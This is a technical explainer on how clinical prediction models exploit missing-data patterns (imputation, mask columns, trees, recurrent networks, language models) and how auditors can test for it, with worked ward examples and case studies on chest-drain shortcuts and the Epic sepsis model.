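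A more sophisticated fill does not change this. If the team estimates lactate from heart rate with a formula, untested patients fall on a sloping line or a curve. With three columns, records with one gap lie on a surface, those with two gaps on a curve, and those with three gaps at a single point. Two surfaces normally cross only along a line that contains almost no patients, so a record's position still reveals which values were missing.

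"Almost any" allows exceptions, and the theorem assumes continuous values, smooth fills and unlimited data. Filling the ward's yes-or-no lactate column with "normal" breaks the first assumption, which is why the signal disappeared. Laboratories also round their results, so a few tested patients will have a lactate of exactly 1.8, the same value as the untested patients.

An auditor who reads "we imputed all missing values" learns almost nothing about whether a model uses the gaps. A quick check is to train a small classifier to predict the mask from the filled-in data. If it succeeds, the data still contains information about which values were missing, though the model under audit may not use it.

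The signal is recoverable in theory but can still be hard to learn. The best predictor's output has to jump at a lactate of exactly 1.8, because the untested patients there differ from tested patients at 1.79 and 1.81. Neural networks normally learn continuous functions, which can only approximate the jump with a very steep notch, and learning that notch takes a lot of data. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that the problem persists in general even when each gap is filled with the best possible estimate of the missing value.

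They also ran simulations with 50 columns, 100,000 training rows and half of all entries deleted. When the chance of a gap depended on the missing value itself, adding mask columns to the filled-in data markedly improved the neural networks' predictions. The mask columns were redundant in principle, but with them the networks didn't have to find the notches.

These results also change what counts as a good fill. *Predicting missing values* (2026) argues that imputation should not be judged only by how closely it recreates the true data, since its purpose is to support a later analysis. For prediction, the benefit of an accurate fill depends on the model. *Imputation for prediction* (2024) points out that a linear model generally predicts better when the fills are more accurate, because it cannot learn a nonlinear function to compensate for inaccurate ones.

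### Why a biased method can predict well

Statisticians have long warned that discarding incomplete records, or filling gaps with an average, gives wrong estimates when the gaps are not random. Yet both methods can produce optimal predictions. Catoire and colleagues resolve the apparent contradiction by distinguishing two probabilities, which they call missingness-unconditional and missingness-conditional:

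P(Y | X_obs) and P(Y | X_obs, M)

The first probability uses only the observed values, and the second also uses the pattern of gaps. One example is a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. Badly injured patients often cannot say what they take, so severe injury is more likely when the answer is missing. The first probability ignores this, so for a patient with a missing answer it equals the rate of severe brain injury among all patients.

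For an untested patient on the ward, the first probability is 7.4% and the second is 2.0%. For a tested patient with high lactate, the second is 55.6%, which comes directly from the records. The first is the death rate among all patients on the ward with high lactate, tested or not, which the records do not contain. If 210 of the untested patients had high lactate, this rate would be between 16.7% and 21.3%, depending on how many of the 14 untested patients who died were among them. If only 14 of the untested patients had high lactate, it would be between 48.1% and 61.5%.

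A researcher who asks how dangerous high lactate is needs the first probability and has to make assumptions about the untested patients to estimate it. A model that predicts the next patient's risk can use the second, and every record is an example of it, because each record shows both the observed values and which values are missing. Dropping the 700 untested patients could therefore badly mislead the researcher but still give the correct risks for the next tested patient, as long as doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way.

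Gaps that depend on the missing value can make prediction easier. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) gives a case in which the outcome always equals a single 0-or-1 column, and that column is missing only when its value is 1, so a missing value means the outcome is 1. The paper also considers a column whose highest values are always missing, as with a meter that cannot read above a certain level. The best fill is then the average of the missing high values, because the average of the recorded values, which most software would use, is too low.

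Multiple imputation, a standard estimation method, is meant to estimate the first probability. It fills each gap several times with random draws from the plausible values, repeats the analysis on each copy and pools the results. On the ward, the average prediction for an untested patient would be 7.4%, because the draws depend on how common high lactate seems to be and not on who went untested. Random draws also scatter the filled-in points off the line at 1.8, which hides the mask far better than a fixed formula does. If a team adds mask columns, the method is meant to estimate the second probability instead.

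An auditor should ask which of the two a team wanted, and should check in the data whether a gap signals higher or lower risk. In Catoire and colleagues' Bordeaux data, gaps were more common among the severely injured: oxygen information was missing for 32.7% of them and 13.7% of the other patients. Yet Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip an oxygen reading when a patient does not look badly hurt, which would make a gap reassuring.

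### Linear models with mask columns

A linear model multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results, so an auditor can work out exactly what it does with a gap. Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues (2022), in *The Missing Indicator Method*, derived the weights that such a model learns when a team fills each gap with the column's average and adds a mask column. If the columns are independent and each value's chance of being missing depends only on that value, the weight on a column's mask is

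γ = E[Y | value missing] − E[Y | value observed]

On the ward, 2.0% of the untested patients and 20.0% of the tested ones died (60 of 300), so γ is −0.18. The weight on lactate is the difference in death rates between high and normal results, 0.556 − 0.048 = 0.508. The fitted model is

risk = 0.20 + 0.508 × (lactate − 0.3) − 0.18 × mask

For an untested patient the filled-in lactate is 0.3, so the middle term vanishes and the risk is 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02. Without the mask column, the weight on lactate is the same but the starting point becomes the whole ward's death rate:

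risk = 0.074 + 0.508 × (lactate − 0.3)

| Group | Actual death rate | Average fill only | Average fill and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate high | 55.6% | 43.0% | 55.6% |
| Lactate normal | 4.8% | −7.8% | 4.8% |
| Lactate not measured | 2.0% | 7.4% | 2.0% |

Without a mask, the model predicts the wrong risk for every group, including the patients with complete data, and predicts a negative risk for one group. It cannot treat 0.3 as a special value, so it puts the untested patients on the same straight line as everyone else. The mask column lets the model predict a risk for them that is not on that line.

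But for a linear model, adding the mask column is only equivalent to choosing a better constant to fill in, as Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) show in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*. On the ward that constant is about −0.05, so the model in effect treats an untested patient as having slightly better than normal lactate. The adjustment is the same for every patient. A missing heart rate might mean that one patient has gone for a walk and another is having an emergency, but a linear model with only these columns cannot use the rest of the record to tell which.

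The weights are harder to interpret when several columns have gaps. If doctors order lactate and blood-gas tests together, the two columns and their masks overlap, so the weight on one mask partly reflects the other. Van Ness and colleagues show that the weights in such a group of columns mix the effects of all the group's gaps. A small weight on the lactate mask is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores missing lactate results.

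Uninformative masks do little harm when data is plentiful, because their weights shrink towards zero. But with many columns and few patients, the model can fit accidental patterns in the masks. Van Ness and colleagues therefore propose keeping only the masks that are statistically associated with the outcome. Their test ignores the other columns, so it can keep a mask that adds no information beyond the observed values.

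### Boosted trees and the default branch

A decision tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether lactate is above a certain level. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. *XGBoost* (2016), which introduced one of the most widely used boosting programs, gives every question a default branch for patients whose value is missing. During training, the program tries sending these patients down each branch and keeps the one that improves the predictions more.

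The tree can split the ward's patients by whether their lactate is high. If untested patients join those with normal results, the death rate is 55.6% in the high branch and 2.6% in the normal branch. If they join those with high results, the rates are 8.1% and 4.8%. The first grouping separates deaths from survivals much better, so the tree sends missing values to the normal branch. Many programs can also split on whether a value is missing, which puts the untested patients in their own branch, with a death rate of 2.0%.

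Unlike a linear model, a tree can also treat the same gap differently in different patients. Each question in the tree has its own default branch, and the questions a patient reaches depend on the answers to earlier ones. A missing lactate result could lower the predicted risk for patients with normal blood pressure and raise it for those with very low blood pressure.

A team can train a boosted-tree model on a table with blanks and get a model that uses the gaps, without ever adding a mask column. *Machine Learning for Zombie Hunting* (2023) deliberately uses this capability to predict which firms are in financial distress from their accounts, including the missing items.

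Auditors can miss two details. Compressed tables often leave out zeros to save space, and the program treats every absent entry in them as missing, so a true zero and a gap can follow the same branch. If a column had no gaps during training, the program also had no evidence for choosing its default branch. It still makes a prediction when a gap appears later, and nothing warns the user that the default is arbitrary.

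### Recurrent networks and the age of a measurement

In intensive care, staff record some values every hour and others once a day, so an hourly table of a patient's stay is mostly blank. A recurrent network reads such a table one hour at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier hours. It can therefore learn from the sequence of gaps as well as from a single gap.

Lipton and colleagues trained networks to predict 128 diagnoses from 13 measurements, using data from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. The table shows the AUC, averaged over the diagnoses, for networks given zeros in place of missing measurements.

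| Input | Logistic regression | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 0.724 | 0.813 |
| Measurements and mask | 0.727 | 0.825 |
| Mask only | 0.692 | 0.783 |

The mask helped the recurrent network more than it helped the linear model. Even a recurrent network given only the mask did better than the linear model given the measurements.

Lipton and colleagues also point out that a network may not need the mask to detect filled-in values. If the team fills gaps by repeating the last measurement, exact repeats can reveal the gaps, and if it fills them with zeros, exact zeros can. Without a mask, their recurrent network did slightly better with zeros (0.813) than with repeated values (0.806), although a zero is medically a much worse guess. This may be because zeros are easier to recognise as gaps, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

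Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, added the time since each variable's last measurement. Their network, GRU-D, assumes that an old result gradually loses its relevance. When a value is missing, the network fills it with a blend of the last result and the average:

filled value = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average

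γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b))

Here δ is the time since the last measurement, and the network learns w and b separately for each variable. Suppose a patient's last lactate was 4.0, the average is 1.8, w is 0.1 per hour and b is 0. After six hours γ is 0.55 and the filled-in value is 3.0. After 24 hours γ is 0.09 and the value is 2.0, almost back to the average. A second set of decay rates fades the network's internal summary, and the network receives the mask directly as well. (The original paper uses 1 for a value that is present.)

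The time since the last measurement, δ, cannot fully replace the mask. Che and colleagues set δ to zero for every variable when the record begins, whether or not anyone took a measurement then. Three hours later, a patient tested once at the start has the same δ as a patient never tested, and only the mask distinguishes them.

The GRU-D paper compared several networks on 19,714 hospital admissions, predicting death from the first 48 hours of data. The AUC was 0.819 when missing values were filled with averages, 0.838 when the mask and times were added as extra inputs, and 0.853 for GRU-D. On a second, smaller intensive-care dataset, adding the mask and times as extra inputs did not help (0.816, against 0.820 with averages alone), while GRU-D reached 0.842. So a particular network may not benefit from the signal even when its inputs contain it.

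Another of their experiments shows the difference between theory and practice more clearly. They took 378 recordings of hand gestures that had no missing values and deleted entries, varying how informative the gaps were about the type of gesture. The networks given filled-in values and no mask performed about equally well however informative the gaps were. In principle they could have recovered the pattern of gaps, but with so little data they apparently did not. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the encoding alone whether a model relies on the gaps.

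### Tabular foundation models

Since about 2025, tabular foundation models, a newer kind of network, have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks for tables. These models train in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A team then supplies its own labelled rows together with the new cases, and the model makes predictions without further training.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one leading model for tables. Before the network processes a cell, the software attaches a 0 or 1 showing whether the value is missing. The successor described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) keeps these indicators, and in September it ranked first among 89 methods on TabArena, a widely used benchmark. A team that chooses the strongest available model for tables may therefore be using missing-value indicators for every column without having decided to.

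The indicators work only if the blanks reach the model. The preparation step that replaced blanks with −1 and 0 was used with an earlier version, TabPFN-2.5. If the same step were used with TabPFN-3, the model would receive no blanks, and every indicator would be set to "present". An auditor has to inspect the whole chain of software, because its first step can disable a feature that the model's documentation describes correctly.

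Other networks for tables give each column a learned code that means "missing", or exclude the missing cells from the calculation. Excluding the cells still preserves the signal, because the set of cells that remains depends on the mask.

None of these methods separates a value that nobody observed from one that cannot exist. Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026), in *NANO*, give the two cases different codes. Their example of the second is "time since previous contact" for a customer whom the company has never contacted. For values that exist but that nobody observed, they replace the yes-or-no mask with a sliding scale:

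input = α × code for the estimate + (1 − α) × code for "not observed"

The confidence α runs from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for a fully trusted measurement. At α = 0 every guess produces the same input, so the choice of guess cannot affect the model's prediction. Values between 0 and 1 represent partial confidence, which an ordinary mask cannot do. If hospitals adopted this method, an auditor would also have to find out who sets α, because the model could learn from a habit of giving some patients' results lower confidence.

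### Language models

A language model receives a patient's record as text, where a missing test can be an absent line or a line that reads "Not measured". Leaving the line out may not hide the gap. Lactate, for example, is a familiar test that one might expect to see in a text about a critically ill patient. In a study of 500 coronary-care patients, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the "Not measured" labels shifted individual estimates but barely changed average performance. They also compared models of different sizes and two kinds of instruction.

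The main models were four versions of Qwen-3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Each model estimated every patient's risk of death five times, because its answers vary from run to run. The implicit instruction was only to consider why values were missing and whether that was informative. The explicit one was to "use the absence of measurements as a protective signal". Both were used in addition to the "Not measured" labels. The table gives the log-loss. Lower is better, and estimating 50% for every patient scores 0.693.

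| Model size | Missing tests left out | Marked "Not measured" | Implicit instruction | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| 8 billion | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| 14 billion | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| 32 billion | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |

The explicit instruction improved every model, while the implicit one helped the two smaller models and hurt the two larger ones. The models could apply a rule about missing tests when the prompt's writer stated it, but they did not reliably work out the right rule for this unit themselves.

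Part of the improvement may have another explanation. If the models initially overestimated the risk of death, any instruction that lowered their estimates would reduce their log-loss, whether or not they used the information about which tests were missing. Their estimates were far off. The 14-billion model's stated risks differed from the actual death rates by about 26 percentage points on average, and by 18 after the explicit instruction. Kobayashi and colleagues have some evidence that the gaps mattered, because the patients whose predictions improved under the explicit instruction tended to be those whose predictions also improved when a logistic regression received the mask. A useful control would be an instruction that asks for lower estimates without mentioning missing tests.

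Showing the models examples of other patients from the same unit, with their outcomes, had mixed effects. With 50 examples and the explicit instruction, the 4-billion model's log-loss fell from 0.836 to 0.391, the lowest figure in the study's comparison of the four sizes. The 14-billion model got worse, with its log-loss rising from 0.426 to 0.515. Some models became overconfident and predicted death for patients who looked like the fatal examples but survived.

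The study also included two 27-billion-parameter models from Google's Gemma family, one of them adapted for medicine, but none of the much stronger models available in late 2026. Those models may infer what a missing test means without help, or they may make the same mistake more persuasively. To find out, an auditor has to run the comparison on the model in use.

The person writing the prompt can also create gaps. Kobayashi and colleagues mention patients who ask a chatbot about a blood test and type in only some of the results. A missing value then reflects what the patient noticed or understood, and a chatbot instructed to treat missing values as a good sign would offer reassurance that no clinician had given.

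## Testing whether a model relies on gaps

An auditor needs one test for whether gaps in the data predict the outcome and another for whether the trained model relies on them, because a model can ignore gaps that predict the outcome or rely on gaps that predict nothing.

### Whether the gaps predict the outcome

The usual test of the data is to train the same kind of model on the mask alone, on the values alone, and on both. The auditor then compares the models' log-loss on patients left out of the training, because extra columns nearly always improve the fit to the training data. The table shows the log-loss each model would have on the ward if new patients died at the same rates and the model had learned those rates exactly.

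| What the model receives | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it predicts 7.4% for everyone) | 0.264 |
| Mask only | 0.219 |
| Lactate, with random results in the gaps | 0.232 |
| Lactate, with "normal" in the gaps | 0.173 |
| Lactate, with the average (0.3) in the gaps | 0.171 |
| Lactate and mask | 0.171 |

The mask alone predicts death better than assigning every patient a 7.4% risk. If the gaps were completely random, this could happen only by luck. But it doesn't show that the gaps are informative in the strict sense. For example, if older patients had more lactate tests and also died more often, the mask would predict death but might add nothing to a model that already had each patient's age.

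The gain from adding the mask to the values is harder to interpret because it depends on how the missing results are filled in. For the same patients, the gain is 0.061 with random results, 0.002 with "normal" and zero with the average. The average already identifies the untested patients, and "normal" groups them with patients whose death rate is fairly similar, so the mask adds little or nothing in these cases. Random results add noise to the lactate column, and much of the 0.061 comes from the model learning which results to ignore.

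Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared 12 methods of handling gaps, some of which used the mask, all with boosted trees. They tested them on 13 prediction tasks, ranging from septic shock to yearly income, from four databases: a French registry of major injuries, the UK Biobank, an intensive-care database from Boston and a US household survey. With 1 as the best rank, filling gaps with the average had a mean rank of 7.5 without the mask and 5.2 with it. Estimating each missing value from the other columns improved from 9.0 to 6.0 with the mask. The trees' own handling of blanks, which needs no mask, ranked 4.3, behind only some much slower methods that combine 100 models. Ranks don't show how large the improvements were, but the pattern was consistent, and the researchers took this as a sign that the gaps were informative.

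A later experiment by two of the same researchers weakens that inference. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 datasets completely at random. The resulting masks could not contain any information about the outcome, yet adding them as inputs generally improved the predictions.

Their suggested explanation is that the mask lets a model switch between prediction rules without first learning to recognise filled-in values. The best rule depends on which values are present, even when gaps are random, as in the earlier example with x₁ and x₂.

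To find out why adding the mask generally improved predictions, Le Morvan and Varoquaux shuffled the entries of each record's mask, so that (0, 0, 1) might become (1, 0, 0). A shuffled mask still shows how many values are missing but not which ones. It worsened the predictions of two neural networks and left those of XGBoost unchanged. The benefit therefore came from knowing which values were missing, not from knowing how many were missing or from having more columns.

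So the gain in the health databases could come from informative gaps, easier switching between rules, or both. Informative gaps probably explain part of it, because test ordering strongly predicted survival in the Boston laboratory data. The benchmark doesn't separate the two effects.

A cleaner test leaves out the incomplete values. The auditor trains one model on the columns that have no gaps, such as age and heart rate, and another on those columns plus the mask. Neither model uses filled-in values, so the mask can't help by marking them, and a mask of random gaps should not improve predictions. On the ward, where lactate is the only column, this comparison is the drop from 0.264 to 0.219. The test can still mislead, because a model too simple to capture the effect of age may use the mask to make up for that. The mask might also improve predictions based on age and heart rate but add nothing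 once the model has the patient's other laboratory results.

### Blanking a result that the patient has

If the gaps predict the outcome, the auditor next tests the model that the hospital uses. The most direct test is to copy a patient's record, delete one value from the copy, and compare the model's predictions for the two versions. The auditor must also remove any traces of the value, such as the time of the test or its contribution to a count of tests, or the record will be inconsistent. Both versions should go through all the software, starting with the first data preparation step.

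The best ward records for this test are those of the 210 patients with a normal lactate, for whom an accurate model predicts a 4.8% risk of death. If the prediction falls to 2.0% when the auditor deletes the lactate result, the model is treating the deleted result like the 700 real blanks, as a sign that no doctor was worried.

A different model might treat the result as merely unknown. It would average the risks for a high and a normal result, weighted by how common each is among tested patients:

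0.3 × 55.6% + 0.7 × 4.8% = 20.0%

This model's prediction rises from 4.8% to 20% because the patient has lost a reassuring result. The prediction of a model whose training data had random results in the gaps would also rise, but less, from 2.8% to 7.4%. The direction of the change therefore distinguishes a model that has learned from the doctors' choices from one that averages over the possible results.

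Deleting a high result would be much less useful. The prediction would fall from 55.6% to 2% under one explanation and to 20% under the other, so the auditor would have to judge by the size of the fall. Records where the two explanations predict opposite changes are generally better for this test.

The auditor can also run the test in reverse by entering a normal result for an untested patient. The first model's prediction then rises from 2.0% to 4.8%, although a normal result should be reassuring. Clinicians may find this version easier to understand, because it shows the prediction rising just because a patient was tested.

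If the prediction does not change, the model may be unable to distinguish the gap from a value. If the team fills gaps with "normal", both copies of the record are identical when they reach the model, and both get 2.6%. But an average change near zero can also hide large changes in individual patients, since the same gap can raise a boosted tree's prediction for one patient and lower it for another. The auditor should look at the changes patient by patient, or at least in groups that clinicians would recognise. With a language model, the auditor should also run each copy several times to distinguish the effect of the gap from ordinary variation between runs.

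### Swapping gaps and retraining

Paired records show how much individual predictions change. Auditors often test how much a model's overall accuracy depends on a column by shuffling that column's values among the patients and measuring how much accuracy drops. Perez-Lebel and colleagues did this for every column in their tasks and found no link between how often a column was blank and how much the model's accuracy depended on it. Even columns with more than 80% of their values missing seemed to matter as much as the others.

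Shuffling a whole column moves the gaps and the values together, so the auditor cannot tell which of them the model relies on. On the ward, shuffling the lactate column among all 1,000 patients would raise the log-loss from 0.171 to about 0.344. If the auditor leaves the high results in place and shuffles only the blanks and the normal results, the log-loss rises to 0.175, so nearly all of the column's importance comes from the high results. Yet replacing a normal result with a blank still cuts a patient's predicted risk by more than half, so a gap can greatly change one patient's prediction while barely affecting overall accuracy.

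When the data has more columns, the auditor should swap gaps only between patients who are similar in things such as age, heart rate and blood pressure. Otherwise a patient in shock may get a blank that no doctor would have left, and the model will have to predict from a combination that never occurred in training. If the model has a separate mask column, the auditor has to move each lactate value together with its mask entry, because shuffling the mask alone would produce records with a high lactate value that is marked as missing.

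Retraining without the mask shows how well a new model could do without that column, not whether the original model relies on it. The new model may find the same signal elsewhere, for example in timestamps or in the fill. On the ward, a new model that received "normal" in place of every gap would have a log-loss of 0.173 instead of 0.171. An auditor who saw only this difference might conclude that the original model ignored the gaps, although it lowers a patient's predicted risk from 4.8% to 2.0% because of a gap. Retraining is more useful later, when the hospital wants to know what it would lose by removing the reliance.

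### When a blank is unlike anything in training

The main risk in a blanking test is that the edited record may look nothing like the training data. The output then changes because the input is strange, and the auditor may mistake this for a learned response to the gap. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion missingness bias. They blacked out square patches of ordinary photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. When parts of a flatworm picture were blacked out, its answers included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Once a quarter of an image was black, the classifier's new answers were mostly unrelated to the original picture.

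Jain and colleagues had better results with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. They could leave patches out instead of painting them black, and the network's prediction usually stayed the same even when they removed large parts of the image. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out also greatly reduced the problem.

In tabular data, the danger depends on how common the gap was in training. A missing lactate is common on the ward, where 700 patients lack the value. A missing heart rate may never have occurred in training, and a boosted tree would then send the patient down an arbitrary default branch. Unusual combinations can cause the same problem, such as a missing lactate in a patient already being treated for septic shock.

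One can measure the bias by comparing how often the model chooses each answer before and after random blanking. If p(c) is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of blanked inputs, then

missingness bias = Σ q(c) × ln(q(c) / p(c))

The sum runs over all the classes and is zero if their shares stay the same. Suppose a classifier finds a tumour in 50% of intact brain scans but in only 20% of the same scans with random patches blanked out. The bias is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19.

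Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a cheap correction called MCal. It leaves the model as it is and adjusts only the raw scores that the model gives to each class. If z is the list of scores for a blanked input, the corrected scores are

Wz + b

MCal fits W and b so that the corrected answer for the blanked input matches the model's answer for the intact input as closely as possible. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total, and Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate set for each proportion of blanked features.

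MCal was tested on medical images, medical exam questions with a language model, and medical tables with XGBoost. It often reduced the bias more than retraining did. XGBoost's built-in handling of blanks made the bias worse on two of the three tables. On one table, the measured bias was 0.10 for the unmodified model, 0.21 with the built-in handling and about 0.00002 with MCal.

In an audit of informative gaps, however, MCal can remove the evidence that the auditor is looking for. It assumes that deleting a value should leave the model's answers unchanged on the whole, which is reasonable for black patches in a scan but not for a missing lactate. Suppose an auditor fits MCal on the ward's 300 tested patients, using a model that treats a blank as reassuring. The model predicts "died" for the 90 patients with high lactate, since their risk is above 50%, and "survived" for the other 210. Once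 their lactate is blank, all 300 look the same, so the best that MCal can do is give each of them a 30% risk. This replaces the 2% risk that revealed the model's reliance on the gap.

Retraining on randomly blanked records has a similar drawback. If the team blanked half of the 300 lactate results and retrained the model, 850 patients would have a blank result, 44 of whom died. The new model would predict a 5.2% risk for patients with a blank instead of 2.0%, because the team had mixed random blanks with the ones doctors left. Both corrections are safer to use on gaps that never occur in practice.

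When a gap occurs in the real data, records with real blanks make a better control. The auditor finds untested patients who resemble the edited ones in every other column and compares the predictions. If the model predicts a risk of about 2% for both groups, the edited records are probably realistic enough. If the edited patients get risks that no similar untested patient gets, the editing itself is the more likely cause. The auditor can also blank a column that should be unrelated to the outcome, since a large change in the predictions would suggest that the model reacts to blanks in general.

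### X-rays with and without chest drains

Cutting an object out of an image tends to leave traces, so auditors of image models often compare real images with and without the object. The best-known case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. A model that has learned to look for the tube will take its absence as a sign that the lung is fine. It will then tend to miss the patients in danger, whose collapsed lungs have not yet been treated.

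Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this problem by reviewing the errors of a neural network built for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases the model had missed had no chest drain. The team then had a radiologist record whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

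Because most of the cases had drains, the overall figure mainly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem automatically by grouping the pneumothorax images by the network's internal representation of them. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a group with few errors and in only 17% of those in a group with many errors. The method failed to separate the relevant groups in a second collection of X-rays, so it can't replace a specialist's review of the errors.

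The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't by itself prove that the model relies on drains. Doctors may put drains in the larger collapses, which would be easier to spot with or without a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers some further evidence from a different collection. Models detected pneumothorax with significantly different accuracy in men and women, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes.

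Stronger evidence comes from tests in which the sick patients have no drain and the healthy ones do. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) built a training set in which 75% of the pneumothorax patients had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. The network's AUC was 0.995 when only the sick test patients had drains, but 0.226 when only the healthy ones did. An AUC below 0.5 means the network usually ranked a healthy person with a drain above a sick person without one. If cases without drains were just harder to see, the AUC would fall towards 0.5 but not below it.

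The network still had some information about the lung itself. When Kina and Petersen adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without drains, the AUC was 0.73 in both comparisons. These figures show how badly such a model can fail, but they can't tell us how badly a particular hospital's model does, because the balanced test set had only 100 images and Kina and Petersen had deliberately created the link between drains and disease.

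Some newer models still have the problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with written text. Five of them detected pneumothorax better when the patients with the disease had drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such difference, but this is little evidence that it avoids the problem, because it detected pneumothorax no better than chance in another collection.

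One of the five, MedCLIP, looked better in a later test. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of it and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, software had produced the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax. The researchers checked five of the images by eye and found drains in three that the software had labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but wrong labels mix the two groups and can hide a real difference between them. An auditor should therefore check a random sample of the labels by eye before trusting a small gap between subgroups.

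### A sepsis model before the clinicians acted

Some hospital models update their predictions throughout a patient's stay, and the information they receive changes as staff become worried. Before anyone suspects sepsis, the record contains no blood culture, no antibiotics and perhaps no lactate test. A model that depends on those entries will do well after staff have acted and badly before, when a warning would be most useful.

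*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product in use at hundreds of US hospitals. The model scored each patient every 20 minutes. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 3,766 of them involving sepsis. For each stay, Kamran and colleagues took the highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the time of the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

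| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria, and the first was most often a lactate test. When scores from after the first order were excluded, the model did no better than guessing. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the model's data unintentionally encoded clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. An Epic spokesperson told the publication that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and had published on its positive impact.

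The AUC may also have fallen because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data of every kind. A typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the formal criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So perhaps 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from earlier and thinner data. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much more it depended on what staff had done, because the two models differ in other ways too.

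The same version also gave late warnings elsewhere. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using this version in August 2025, according to Epic.

Epic's second version, a boosted-tree model that each hospital can adjust to its own records, did much better on the same kind of test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan, where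 the first version had failed, the two figures were 0.82 and 0.80. The second version apparently depends much less on those orders than the first did.

The results still call for some caution because the study left out patients who met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, following Epic's advice not to use the model's scores for them. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The AUC also depends on how predictions are scored. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when counting every prediction separately.

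Cutting off the data at the first order also removes only the signs of suspicion that the researchers listed. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may take the blood pressure every half hour, well before a doctor orders anything, and a model could learn from those extra readings. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do without the staff's judgement has to ask the staff what they do first when a patient worries them, and set the cut-off at that point.

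## Why explanation tools overlook absent features, and what reveals them

To blank a value or remove an object, an auditor has to know which one to try. When auditors don't know, they often use explanation tools, which are meant to show what a model's output depends on. Attribution tools score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Feature visualisation looks for inputs that maximise the activity of one unit, a node in the network that outputs a single number. In their usual form, both identify things that are present in the input, so they tend to miss cases where a model responds to the absence of something.

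### What attribution measures

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a widely used attribution method called integrated gradients. It compares an input x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black picture. The method moves from the baseline to the input in small steps and measures at each step how sensitive the output f is to feature i. It then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in that feature:

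attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

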